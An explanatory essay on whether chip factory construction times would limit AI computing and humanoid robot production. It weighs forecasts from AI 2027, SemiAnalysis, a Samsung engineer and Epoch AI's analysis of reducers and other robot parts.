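# Chip factory construction times as a limit on robots and AI computing

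## How chips are made and what fast robot scenarios assume

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits, and a chip factory is called a fab, short for fabrication plant. Fabs are among the most expensive factories in the world, and a new one takes years to plan, build, equip and bring to full output. That wait matters to forecasts in which AI systems overtake human experts and then direct the building of millions of robots within a few years. Robots need chips to see, compute and move, and the AI systems directing the work also run on chips, in data centres. People who have studied this disagree about whether the wait for new fabs would stop such a build-out, only delay it, or hardly matter because some other part would run short sooner.

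### From wafer to chip

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon. Most new chip factories, or fabs, use wafers 300 mm across. Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, reported that the industry expected to start 18 fab projects in 2025, 15 for 300 mm wafers and three for the older 200 mm size. Inside the fab, machines coat the wafer with a thin film, project a pattern onto it with light, etch the pattern into the film, and implant other elements to change how the silicon conducts. They repeat this process for each layer. An advanced chip takes a thousand steps or more, and the wafer spends months in the fab before it is covered in identical chips that can be sawn apart.

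A node is a generation of the chipmaking process. Engineers name nodes in nanometres (28 nm, 7 nm, 3 nm), and a smaller number means more transistors per square millimetre, although the figure stopped matching any measured feature long ago. Leading-edge chips, here meaning 7 nm and below, come from the newest nodes and include the processors that train and run AI models. Their finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. Mature-node chips, here meaning 28 nm and above, are made with older processes and cheaper equipment. They are still useful because motor controllers gain little from smaller transistors, and chips that switch large currents cannot use tiny ones at all.

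A fab's capacity is usually measured by the number of wafers it can start per month. Its output of working chips is that number multiplied by the number of chips that fit on a wafer and by the yield, the share of chips that work. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, is so large that only about 60 fit on a 300 mm wafer. A fab that started 20,000 wafers a month and got a 70% yield would make about 840,000 H100s a month. More than 6,000 small control chips of 10 square millimetres fit on a wafer of the same size, so a figure for chip capacity means very little unless it specifies the chip.

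After sawing, packaging gives each chip a protective case and contacts large enough for a circuit board. AI processors need a more demanding process called advanced packaging, which sets the processor and several stacks of memory side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring between them. This high-bandwidth memory consists of ordinary working-memory chips in stacks of eight, twelve or sixteen, and it comes from different fabs, mostly belonging to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A shortage at the logic fab, the memory fab or the packaging plant can therefore delay an AI processor.

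### The stages of building a fab

Leading-edge and mature-node fabs are built in much the same sequence. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, gave figures for a large modern fab in a talk covered by Semiconductor Digest. The project costs more than $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the building, and most of the rest is spent on machines. Construction takes 30–40 million working hours and 785,000 cubic yards of concrete.

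*Site and design.* The owner needs land with little ground vibration, a very large and steady supply of electricity and water, and permits. Builders cannot start the foundations until the permits are issued. Design cannot go far until the owner has chosen a manufacturing process, because it determines which machines the floor must carry and which gases and chemicals the pipes must supply.

*Building shell.* Contractors pour foundations, raise the frame and lay thick floors that damp vibration. They must seal the building against weather and dust before crews can build the cleanroom inside.

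*Cleanroom.* Builders next install the filters, fans, ducts and pipework that keep the air almost free of particles and deliver ultrapure water, gases and chemicals. Blaschitz's example factory has 40,000 square metres of cleanroom. Production machines can enter an area once it passes tests for particle count, temperature, humidity and vibration.

*Tool move-in.* The industry calls its production machines tools, and this fab has about 2,000 of them. Each needs about 50 connections to utilities such as power, gas, water and exhaust, or about 100,000 connections in total. Owners order tools long before the cleanroom is ready because toolmakers have order backlogs. A wafer has to pass through every step of the process, so a fab that lacks even one type of tool can't finish any chips.

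During qualification, engineers run test wafers, look for defects, adjust the settings and run more wafers. Faster analysis shortens the time between runs, but each full run still takes as long as a wafer needs to go through the fab. Finished chips then go through reliability tests under heat and electrical stress. A standard test lasts 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and customers will not buy chips for cars or servers until they have the results.

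A factory starts volume production, meaning regular output for customers, well below full capacity. During the ramp to full capacity, the owner installs the remaining tools and raises the yield, both of which increase the number of good chips.

These stages overlap. Tools can enter one finished hall while builders work on the next, and an owner copying a process from a sister fab has less to work out during qualification. Published construction times also start and end at different points. Blaschitz gave about 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan and 38 months for fabs in the United States. Both figures leave out the ramp, and the American one runs from permitting and design to the start of wafer production.

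### The chips in a humanoid robot

A humanoid robot's body is made of much the same things as a car. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* lists metal, motors, batteries and electronics. The electronics can be roughly grouped by what they do.

The robot's most advanced chip is its main processor, which interprets camera images and computes the robot's movements. In capable robots, it is made on a leading-edge node or one close to it. The working memory and storage chips come from the memory makers' own fabs. Almost all the other chips are made on mature nodes. Each motorised joint needs a small controller that computes how to drive the motor, a driver chip, and power transistors that switch the current. Power chips manage the battery and convert its voltage for the rest of the robot. The sensor chips include image sensors for the cameras, inertial sensors that help the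 robot balance, and chips that measure the angle of each joint and the force on it.

The main processor and its memory account for most of the value of a robot's chips, but most of the chips are cheap ones, such as two-dollar motor drivers, because every joint needs its own. The robot can't work without these chips any more than it can without its main processor.

### What *AI 2027* assumes about robots

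*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario of how AI might overtake human ability. Its writers, who include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, offered it as a best guess and gave it two endings. In the ending where development does not slow down, a fictional American company has superintelligent AI by December 2027, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

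In the AI 2027 scenario, the robots arrive in 2028. The United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones where AI does the central planning and the government waives red tape. Human workers build the first factories, with the AI instructing them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new manufacturing capacity is used to build more manufacturing capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month. AI 2027 estimates that an isolated economy of this kind would double in about a year, and that trade with the ordinary human economy makes the doubling faster. By early 2030, robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean.

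Robot production starts quickly in the scenario because existing factories switch to making robots, as American car plants switched to making aircraft and tanks during the Second World War. An appendix puts the conversion at about five times the wartime speed. The AI Futures Project called this a reasonable guess if a million superintelligences ran the process, but said it was very uncertain.

The appendix roughly estimates the doubling time by comparing a factory's weight with the weight of what it produces. The Empire State Building has 2.77 million square feet of floor and weighs 365,000 tons. At the same weight per square foot, Tesla's 4.5-million-square-foot Shanghai factory would weigh about 590,000 tons, and probably less, since a tall building needs stronger supports. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year, which weigh about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in total. A car factory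 thus produces more than its own weight in cars within a year, and perhaps a fully robotic economy could copy itself as quickly.

This argument is reasonable for assembly plants, but it leaves out their suppliers. The Shanghai factory buys steel, battery cells and chips from other plants, and an economy that copies itself has to copy those plants too. The writers considered whether raw materials would run out, and answered that superintelligent AIs would find new mines and new ways to process ore. These passages do not mention chips for the robots. Converting car plants would not obviously supply the chips either, because a car plant has presses, welding lines and people who fit motors, but no cleanroom. In the scenario's first year, the chips would have to come from fabs already built or under construction. Even if a fab took only Blaschitz's 20 months to build, one begun in December 2027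 would open around August 2029, eight months after the zones are supposed to reach a million robots a month.

One of the scenario's footnotes gives a partial answer. It says that trade matters most early on, when the robot economy is small and can rely on shipments from the human economy. Those shipments could include chips. Counting the existing chips would show whether there are enough, but the scenario does not do this.

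### What *AI 2027* assumes about AI chips

Chips also provide the computing power for the AI itself. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that scarce computing power might slow AI progress and, separately, that factory construction times might slow the automation of the economy. If both held, AI would get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and then get smarter again, in a cycle lasting decades. The scenario addresses the computing limit through better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips and, according to Alexander, account for about half of all AI scaling since 2020.

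The scenario still needs a great many new chips. Its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projects that the world's stock will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. The projection multiplies a 1.35-fold yearly increase in computing power per unit of chip area by a 1.65-fold yearly increase in the quantity of chips.

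The 1.65 figure comes from packaging and memory. Dean expected the raw capacity of both advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to double each year, then divided by about 1.2 because each generation is harder to make. Wafers were not the limit, since TSMC in Taiwan, which makes about 90% of AI processors, used at most 3% of the output of its 5 nm and 3 nm lines for them in 2023. Those lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity. AI chip output could double every year and still take no more than about 40% of the lines' capacity by 2027.

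But AI chip production can grow this way only while there are wafers left to take from other products, such as phones and laptops. While AI's share of wafers is small, its chip output can rise much faster than total fab capacity. TSMC's leading-edge capacity was growing only about 15% a year. Once AI's share is large, further growth has to come mostly from new fabs, so Dean expected wafer limits to cut the growth of AI chip production after 2027 from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

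At 1.25-fold growth a year, chip production takes about three years to double, while the robot economy in the same scenario doubles in one year or less, starting in 2028. These figures do not strictly contradict each other, because Dean made the production estimates largely independent of the scenario's later events. The estimates therefore leave out whatever superintelligent engineers might do to speed up fab construction. They also cover only AI processors, not the motor and power chips that a robot also needs. Chips would also keep improving 1.35-fold a year, so the computing power produced annually would grow about 1.7-fold a year. Anyone who accepts both figures still has to explain how chip supply would catch up. In the supplement's forecast for 2027, AI-designed hardware helps only a little, raising the average chip's efficiency to 2.4 times the H100's instead of 2.2.

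### How the authors have revised their dates

For most of 2026, the AI Futures Project thought its scenario *AI 2027* had been somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In the spring, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a forecast, but in it superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

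In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their AI forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. If nobody deliberately slows down, they all now expect an AI that a company would choose over its entire human research staff to arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

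These revisions concern AI research rather than factories, but they also affect when chips are needed. In the scenario, production reaches a million robots a month about a year after superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives earlier, so does the demand for robot chips, but the fabs now under construction still open on their original dates. Faster progress in AI software therefore makes the robot build-out depend more on fabs started before the build-out began.

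### Delay, rate and level

Calling chips a "bottleneck" can mean at least three things. A constraint can delay the start of growth, after which growth runs at full speed. It can slow growth for as long as the constraint lasts. Or it can cap output, so that growth stops when output reaches the cap.

Take an invented robot industry that makes 100,000 robots a year and could, with nothing in its way, double its output every year.

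| Constraint | Output in year 3 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800,000 | 6.4 million | 102 million |
| Three-year delay, then doubling every year | 100,000 | 800,000 | 12.8 million |
| Doubling every two years | 283,000 | 800,000 | 3.2 million |
| Cap at 2 million a year | 800,000 | 2 million | 2 million |

In year 3, the delay looks worst and the cap has no visible effect. By year 6, the delayed industry and the slow one are level. By year 10, the delayed industry is far ahead and will reach 102 million just three years late, while the slow one needs another decade. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about fabs and still disagree about whether fabs matter, if one is asking about 2029 and the other about 2040.

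Physical growth may well face more than one of these at once. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, it starts after the rapid improvement of AI software and is slower at first, which combines a delay with a lower rate. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* treats the time needed to build robot factories as a delay, since output cannot rise much above its present trend until they open. In the most comparable cases that Epoch AI examined, wartime demand changed the rate, making production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast.

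A fab's construction lag, the time between committing resources and first output, can cap chip supply, delay growth or lower the growth rate. Over a period shorter than the lag, it caps supply, because the only chips available come from existing fabs, fabs already under construction and other buyers who give up theirs. Over a longer period, if a large outside economy can pay for and equip as many fabs as the robot builders want, all at the same time, the lag delays growth without lowering its rate. It lowers the rate when the robot economy has to build fabs out of its own output, because the wait then recurs in every round of growth.

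A simple model gives the size of that last effect. Each unit of capacity can build r units of new capacity a year, and the new capacity starts work L years later. Steady growth at a continuous rate g must then satisfy g = r × e^(−gL). With no lag, g equals r, and r = 0.69 means doubling every year. With the same r, a one-year lag stretches the doubling time to about 1.6 years, and a three-year lag to about 2.4. The three-year lag adds only about 1.4 years because the construction of fabs begun in different years overlaps, but it still rules out an economy that doubles every year unless r is much higher.

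All of this applies only where chips are the binding constraint, meaning they run out first and adding more of any other input doesn't increase output. If there are enough chips for a million robots but only enough precision joint gears for half a million, half the chips will go unused.

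## The view that chip factories would set the pace

People who expect chips to hold back a robot build-out argue that a company can fit out an empty car plant for robots in months, but the robots' processors have to come from chip factories that were planned years earlier. A very capable AI could design a better robot or a better chip, but it would still have to wait for a factory that could make it.

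Tesla expects to start producing its humanoid robot, Optimus, well before a new chip meant for it reaches volume production. In January 2026, Tesla announced the end of its Model S and Model X cars. By July, it was building an Optimus line in the space they had occupied at its Fremont factory and expected to start production soon (Tesla, 2026). Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 to make the chip, called AI6, which is also meant for a supercomputer. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reported that Tesla was aiming for volume production in mid-2028. Analysts cited in TrendForce's *Tesla Taps Samsung for A16 Chips* expected output to peak between 2029 and 2032. AI6's predecessor, AI5, had already been delayed from 2026 to 2027.

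Those three years include chip design as well as fab construction, and designing an advanced chip can take more than a year. A robot maker could save time by using an existing processor, but it would still need a fab with spare capacity to make more.

### Musk's case for his own fab

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has argued since 2025 that outside suppliers can't make enough chips for his plans. At Tesla's shareholder meeting that November, he promised that production of the Optimus robot would grow faster than that of any product before it, according to Just Auto, a trade news site. Tesla was then relying on TSMC and Samsung for its AI chips, and Musk told the meeting that even their best case was "still not enough", as quoted in Business Standard's *Musk says Tesla needs to build 'gigantic' chip fab plant*.

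On Tesla's earnings call in January 2026, Musk said the company would have to build a large American fab for logic, memory and packaging to remove a "probable constraint in three or four years", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla Needs to Build Its Own Factory to Make Chips* (2026). A Chinese summary of the same call, Tesla's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, adds that the company considered its chip supply safe for the next three years. So Musk was forecasting a shortage from about 2029, when he hopes to be making robots in very large numbers.

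By July 2026 Musk was making the point more strongly, saying on Tesla's earnings call that without its own fab the company would be unable to scale up Optimus because "we simply won't have enough AI chips". *Tesla confirms equipment orders for TeraFab, targets in-house chip production* (Chen, 2026) reported that Tesla had by then ordered equipment for a development fab in Austin. Tesla and SpaceX aim for volume production at the full project, a joint venture called Terafab, in late 2028, a date Musk calls "very aggressive" in *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* (Cherney, 2026).

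Fortune (2026) reported that Terafab would make one type of chip for cars, robotaxis and Optimus, and a more powerful type for computing in space. Musk expected the vast majority of the chips to go to xAI, the AI company that SpaceX bought in February, rather than to robots. The robot shortage he predicts is therefore partly a result of his AI plans, which need chips from the same kinds of fab.

Musk's forecast also assumes that he will meet his own production targets. He has often missed his dates, as Cherney noted, and if Optimus production grows more slowly than he plans, the existing chip suppliers will be enough for longer. On the July call, he expected a slow start because every part of the robot is new and no supply chain for the parts existed. By his own account, then, chips would limit Optimus later, once Tesla can build the rest of the robot in large numbers.

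### A Samsung engineer's estimate

An engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States, who has spent more than three years developing AI models for chip production, has tried to estimate how much AI could speed up chipmaking as a whole. The engineer assumes that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed arrives tomorrow, and accepts that it would take over fab design, scheduling and defect analysis and help train technicians. Some engineering work might go 100 to 1,000 times faster.

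After that, only the physical work would be left, which the engineer thinks already takes most of the time. Assembling an EUV machine takes four or five months, or seven to nine with installation in the fab, and the companies that make its parts have their own limits. Each test of new settings still takes months, because a wafer needs that long to pass through the fab. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength. Better planning might cut three to six months from construction, which now takes 18 to 38 months.

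The engineer expects little more from humanoid robots, even if capable ones were available now. Advanced fabs already run automatically, apart from maintenance and repair. A robot that fitted the wrong seal to a machine could cause enormous losses, so owners would test robots for months before trusting them, and even perfectly reliable ones might raise output by less than 1%. Samsung's management sounds keener. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026), the head of AI at Samsung's chip division presented a plan in March 2026 for a fab run with AI and humanoids, in which robots would inspect the equipment. The two positions are compatible, because inspection robots can save labour without giving the fab more machines.

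The engineer therefore concludes that AI and robots together would raise the growth rate of chip manufacturing by 20–30% over the next two or three years. This is a percentage of the existing growth rate, so the increase is much smaller than 20–30 percentage points. The last column below shows the extra capacity this would add after three years.

| | Growth per year now | With AI and robots | Extra capacity after three years |
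|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 7% | 8.4–9.1% | 4–6% |
| Advanced chips (below 7 nm) | 14% | 16.8–18.2% | 8–11% |

Even if it grew 18.2% a year, advanced chipmaking capacity would take just over four years to double, while the robot economy in *AI 2027* doubles in a year or less.

The engineer is 70–80% confident about the list of bottlenecks but calls the 20–30% "ultimately a guess", based on personal experience and on reading about how long fabs take to expand. The engineer did not calculate the figure from the list. A rough check suggests the figure is reasonable on its own terms. If capacity is growing at 14% a year and every new fab opens three to six months early, world capacity is about 3–7% higher than it would otherwise be. Better yields could plausibly supply the rest of the 8–11%.

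But this holds only if companies spend about as much on fabs as they already plan to. The 14% is a forecast of what chipmakers will choose to build, and they might build far more if AI made chips much more valuable. AI could also expand the industries around chipmaking, such as energy, materials and machine tools. That would take longer but could eventually add more than 30%. The estimate also assumes AI that does office work at ten times human speed, which is much weaker than the superintelligence in *AI 2027*, so it doesn't directly test that scenario.

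The engineer lists several developments that would prove the estimate too low. AI might learn to predict yield without running real wafers, or find a way to pattern chips without EUV. Builders might get concrete that hardens in hours. The easiest sign to watch for is an increase in ASML's output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, which would suggest that the obstacles had been mostly organisational. The engineer also acknowledges that AI could improve very quickly through better algorithms, which need no new chips.

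### Fabs and tools as the limit on AI computing

Dylan Patel makes the most developed case that chips limit AI computing in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip factories, chip orders and data centres. He expects chips to be the main limit on AI computing up to 2030, mainly because chip production takes longest to expand. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, compared with less than a year for a data centre, and Amazon has built some data centres in eight months. Shortages of advanced packaging and then of electricity held AI companies back in earlier years, but Patel thinks both were easier to fix.

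AI companies have also taken over most of the wafers they could get from phones and laptops. Dean had expected plenty to remain through 2027, but by March 2026 Patel thought there were hardly any left. Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, and was getting most of TSMC's 3 nm wafers. Patel said that when Google suddenly wanted more of its own AI chips, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. If Patel is right, AI chip production reached the wafer limit at least a year before Dean expected.

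Patel thinks the limit will move again in 2028 or 2029, from fabs to the EUV machines inside them. He starts with a one-gigawatt data centre full of Nvidia's Rubin processors. It needs about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm chips, 6,000 of 5 nm chips and 170,000 of memory. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes nearly 600,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of new computing each year therefore takes about three and a half machines. Together they cost about $1.2 billion, and the data centre they supply costs about $50 billion.

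The world had 250 to 300 EUV machines when Patel spoke. He expected ASML to add about 70 in 2026, rising to a little over 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the world total to about 700. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts of new computing a year.

Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year is about ten times the data centre capacity the United States was adding in 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use about a quarter of that ceiling. Musk's Terafab aims for a terawatt of computing a year, five times what Patel thinks all the world's EUV machines could support. The ceiling also rises slowly. Going from 250–300 machines to 700 in about five years means growth of 18–23% a year, slightly above the Samsung engineer's range for advanced chips. Patel left out improvements in the machines themselves, which have more than doubled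 in capability since the first ones, so the ceiling should rise somewhat faster.

His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why chipmakers couldn't fall back on 7 nm chips, which they can make without EUV. Dylan Patel thought they might if computing became valuable enough, but expected such chips to perform much worse than their arithmetic speed suggests. AI models run on many chips at once, and moving data between chips is far slower than moving it within one. As evidence, he said that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips differ in performance by about 20 times on some large models, but by only two or three times in arithmetic speed. He also said that both are made on the same node, so most of that gap must come from design and networking. Engineers could bring some of those improvements to a new 7 nm chip, which weakens the example as evidence for his view.

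Patel's account also suggests that the limit exists partly because ASML and its suppliers don't expect anyone to want several hundred machines a year, so they are planning for about 100. They could have started expanding earlier. An order large enough to convince them might still raise output in the 2030s, but it would come too late to change much by 2028. SemiAnalysis sells its data to hedge funds and chip companies, so Patel has a business interest in finding shortages, though he says nearly all his customers complain that his numbers are too high.

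### Limits on computing and limits on robots

Patel and the Samsung engineer mostly argue that chips limit AI computing. Musk adds that chips will limit the number of robots. Either claim could be true without the other, though people often treat them as one.

AI companies can run short of processors while robot makers still get all they need. An AI company will buy as many processors as it can pay for, because more computing lets it serve more customers and train better models, while a robot maker needs a fixed number for each robot. A shortage raises the price of leading-edge chips for both, but if the processor is a small part of a robot's cost, the robot maker can pay the higher price and keep building robots, leaving slightly fewer chips for data centres. Patel also described this effect on data centres, arguing that robots need leading-edge chips because they have little power to spare,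 so millions of humanoids would lower his 200-gigawatt ceiling.

Robots can also run some of their AI models in data centres. Patel suggested that a large model there could do the planning and send each robot instructions one to ten times a second, while a smaller model on board worked out how hard to grip a cup. This would be cheaper, since a data centre can process requests from many robots together. Each robot could use a simpler processor, but it would depend on AI computing in data centres. If they were short of chips, a company might be able to build a million robots but not run them all well.

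Conversely, a shortage of motor drivers would stop robot production but leave AI computing almost untouched, because motor drivers come from mature-node fabs that don't use EUV. Patel's calculation doesn't help estimate how likely such a shortage is. The Samsung engineer's 7% covers all kinds of chips, but the argument behind it is about whether AI can speed up production of its own processors, and it includes robots only as possible fab workers.

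Musk's forecast is therefore the only direct claim here that a shortage of processors will limit the number of robots, and his contract with Samsung is a way to avoid such a shortage. Patel pointed out that Samsung makes very few AI chips for other companies, so in Texas Musk's robots don't have to compete with data centres for wafers as they would at TSMC. Processors would limit Optimus only if Tesla built enough robots to use all the chips that Samsung and Tesla's other suppliers can make, or if AI companies started buying up Samsung's capacity too.

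## The view that mechanical parts and robot factories would run short first

Tesla can run out of robot processors only if it gets enough of everything else a robot needs. In an April 2026 report for the research group Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière examined those other needs and concluded that precision gears are the part closest to limiting humanoid production, and that new factories would hold output back for at least the first several months.

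They assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that demand is almost unlimited and money is no obstacle. Human engineers, managers and workers still run the expansion. Their estimates are therefore a baseline for what people could do, whereas in *AI 2027* superintelligent AI runs the expansion.

### Present output and past surges

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, which would put about 75 million humanoids in the world by 2031 if it continued. They are wary of this trend because doubling is easy when starting from a few hundred robots, and because most buyers wanted them for research or publicity. MERICS, a German institute that studies China,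 reported that humanoids in Chinese factories were still only half as efficient as people.

So far, output has stayed close to the trend. The market research firm Counterpoint counted over 38,000 humanoid robot shipments in the first three quarters of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Another quarter like the third would bring the year's total to about 55,000, which would mean a doubling time of just under seven months. The counts are rough, though. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gave two world totals, 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone.

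To see what a surge in demand might do, Denain and Rivière compared yearly production growth before and after several wars began. In the Second World War, growth rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year for American fighters, from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold for American tanks, and from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold for Soviet tanks. The wartime growth factors were 1.4 to 2.2 times the earlier ones. Two of their other cases fall outside that range. American synthetic rubber production, which started from almost nothing, went from no growth to 4.65-fold a year, while growth in small military drone production rose only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold after Russia invaded Ukraine.

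They then assume that by the end of 2027 humanoid output is running at 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year. A wartime speed-up would raise that to 3.5- to 5.5-fold. Three years of such growth gives 9–34 million humanoids a year, which they round to 10–30 million. The starting rate still looks reasonable, since TrendForce expects shipments of up to 150,000 in 2027, according to 第一财经's *集邦咨询：预估2027年全球人形机器人出货量上看15万台* (2026), and if output rises through the year, the rate in December could well be above 200,000.

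The wartime cases show that production of complicated machines can physically grow this fast, but not which robot part would run short first. Governments at war could also order whole industries to switch products. However, a robot that can replace a worker might attract far more money than tanks did.

### How long a robot factory takes

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Epoch AI puts the time to build a new robot factory at 6–9 months in the best case in China, where 10–12 months is more usual, and at two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing Western car plant takes 6–10 months. A Chinese robot factory could therefore open in less than half the 20 months that Blaschitz gave for a very fast Taiwanese fab.

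The conversion estimate can now be compared with Tesla's Optimus line at Fremont. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reported that the line had started production by October, about nine months after Tesla announced the end of the cars it used to build there, which is within the estimated range. But the line is designed for a million robots a year, and Musk said that roughly that rate, 20,000 a week, was at least another year away. He expected the slowest supplier of some 10,000 parts to limit how fast production could grow.

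The hands were the hardest part to engineer. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) had already reported in September that hands were breaking and suppliers couldn't keep up. Tesla started the line without waiting for its new AI5 processor, which it plans to add in April 2027. At least in this case, getting enough good parts is taking longer than converting the building.

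Floor space and labour look less difficult. Agility Robotics, an American company, aims to build 10,000 humanoids a year in a 70,000-square-foot factory. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the figure for car plants. Ten million humanoids a year would then need 110 million square feet, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000–120,000 plant workers.

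A newer Chinese factory suggests a somewhat larger area. UBTECH opened a plant of about 14,000 square metres in Liuzhou in September 2026 that is meant to make more than 10,000 robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). That is about 0.07 robots per square foot, so making ten million a year would take around 150 million square feet. Both figures rest on targets, and Agility's factory was making only 150–500 robots a year when Epoch AI looked at it.

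### Counting the parts

Epoch AI estimates how many robots the supply of each part would allow per year by dividing the world's yearly output of the part by the number each robot needs. Reducers, the gear units between a motor and a joint, have the lowest limits. A reducer trades a motor's high speed for more torque, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg.

There are three main kinds of reducer. Precision planetary reducers suit load-bearing joints such as thighs. The world makes about 3 million of them a year, and Epoch AI's example robot has six, so that is enough for 500,000 robots. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and the 2 million made each year are also enough for 500,000 robots, at four per robot. Strain-wave reducers, which fit into tight spaces such as wrists, are more plentiful, at about 12 million a year, enough for a million robots.

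The ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year is about 30 times what the world made in 2025. The table shows how many humanoids the current output of each part could supply, and how much that output would have to grow to supply ten million.

| Part | Humanoids a year from current output | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
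| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a push | 1.5 million | 7-fold |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million each | 4-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2-fold |

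So reducers are only the first problem, because building ten million humanoids a year would also take much more of everything else in the table. The table leaves out cameras, small motion sensors, bearings and batteries because the world already makes so many. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the 7 billion cameras made each year.

Each ceiling assumes that robot makers get the world's whole supply, but other industries need the same parts. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, told the US Commerce Department in 2025 that suppliers would probably put their main customers, such as aerospace companies, ahead of small and varied orders from robot makers. However, Epoch AI thinks public data may miss some existing production of motors, screws and sensors, which would make the ceilings too low.

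The ceilings also depend on the robot's design. Epoch AI's example, a fairly cheap robot without very dexterous hands, uses 22 reducers of three kinds. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators (powered joints) in its body and 50 more in its hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. If each needed a reducer, one Optimus would use more than three times as many as Epoch AI's robot. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the others, so existing factories might not be able to make them. But many warehouse and light factory jobs don't need dexterous hands, and robots with simple grippers have already done quite precise work.

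CSET called it "nearly impossible" to estimate demand for robot parts, because no standard list of parts exists and companies keep their data private. The figures for strain-wave reducers support this. *Humanoid Robotics*, from the investor's newsletter calypsoresearch, forecasts that humanoids in 2028 will need about three times the present world capacity. Its robot forecasts imply a need for roughly 5–8 million reducers, which would put present capacity at around 2 million, about a sixth of Epoch AI's figure of 12 million. If the lower figure is right, strain-wave reducers would limit humanoids well before the other two kinds. The ceiling of 500,000 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

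### Whether reducer makers could catch up

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to grow substantially. Reducers need micrometre rather than nanometre accuracy and can be made without a cleanroom. Chinese firms are investing heavily, accept low margins, and work close to their suppliers and customers. Under current plans, output should at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand surged, it might rise 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year.

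McKinsey is less hopeful about strain-wave reducers. It considers them harder to scale than electronics, because makers need dedicated tools, precise measuring equipment and long qualification tests. calypsoresearch estimates that a new company takes about five years to qualify at industrial grade. It also says that most roller-screw grinding machines come from Germany, Japan and Switzerland. If five years were typical, expanding reducer production would take longer than expanding fab capacity.

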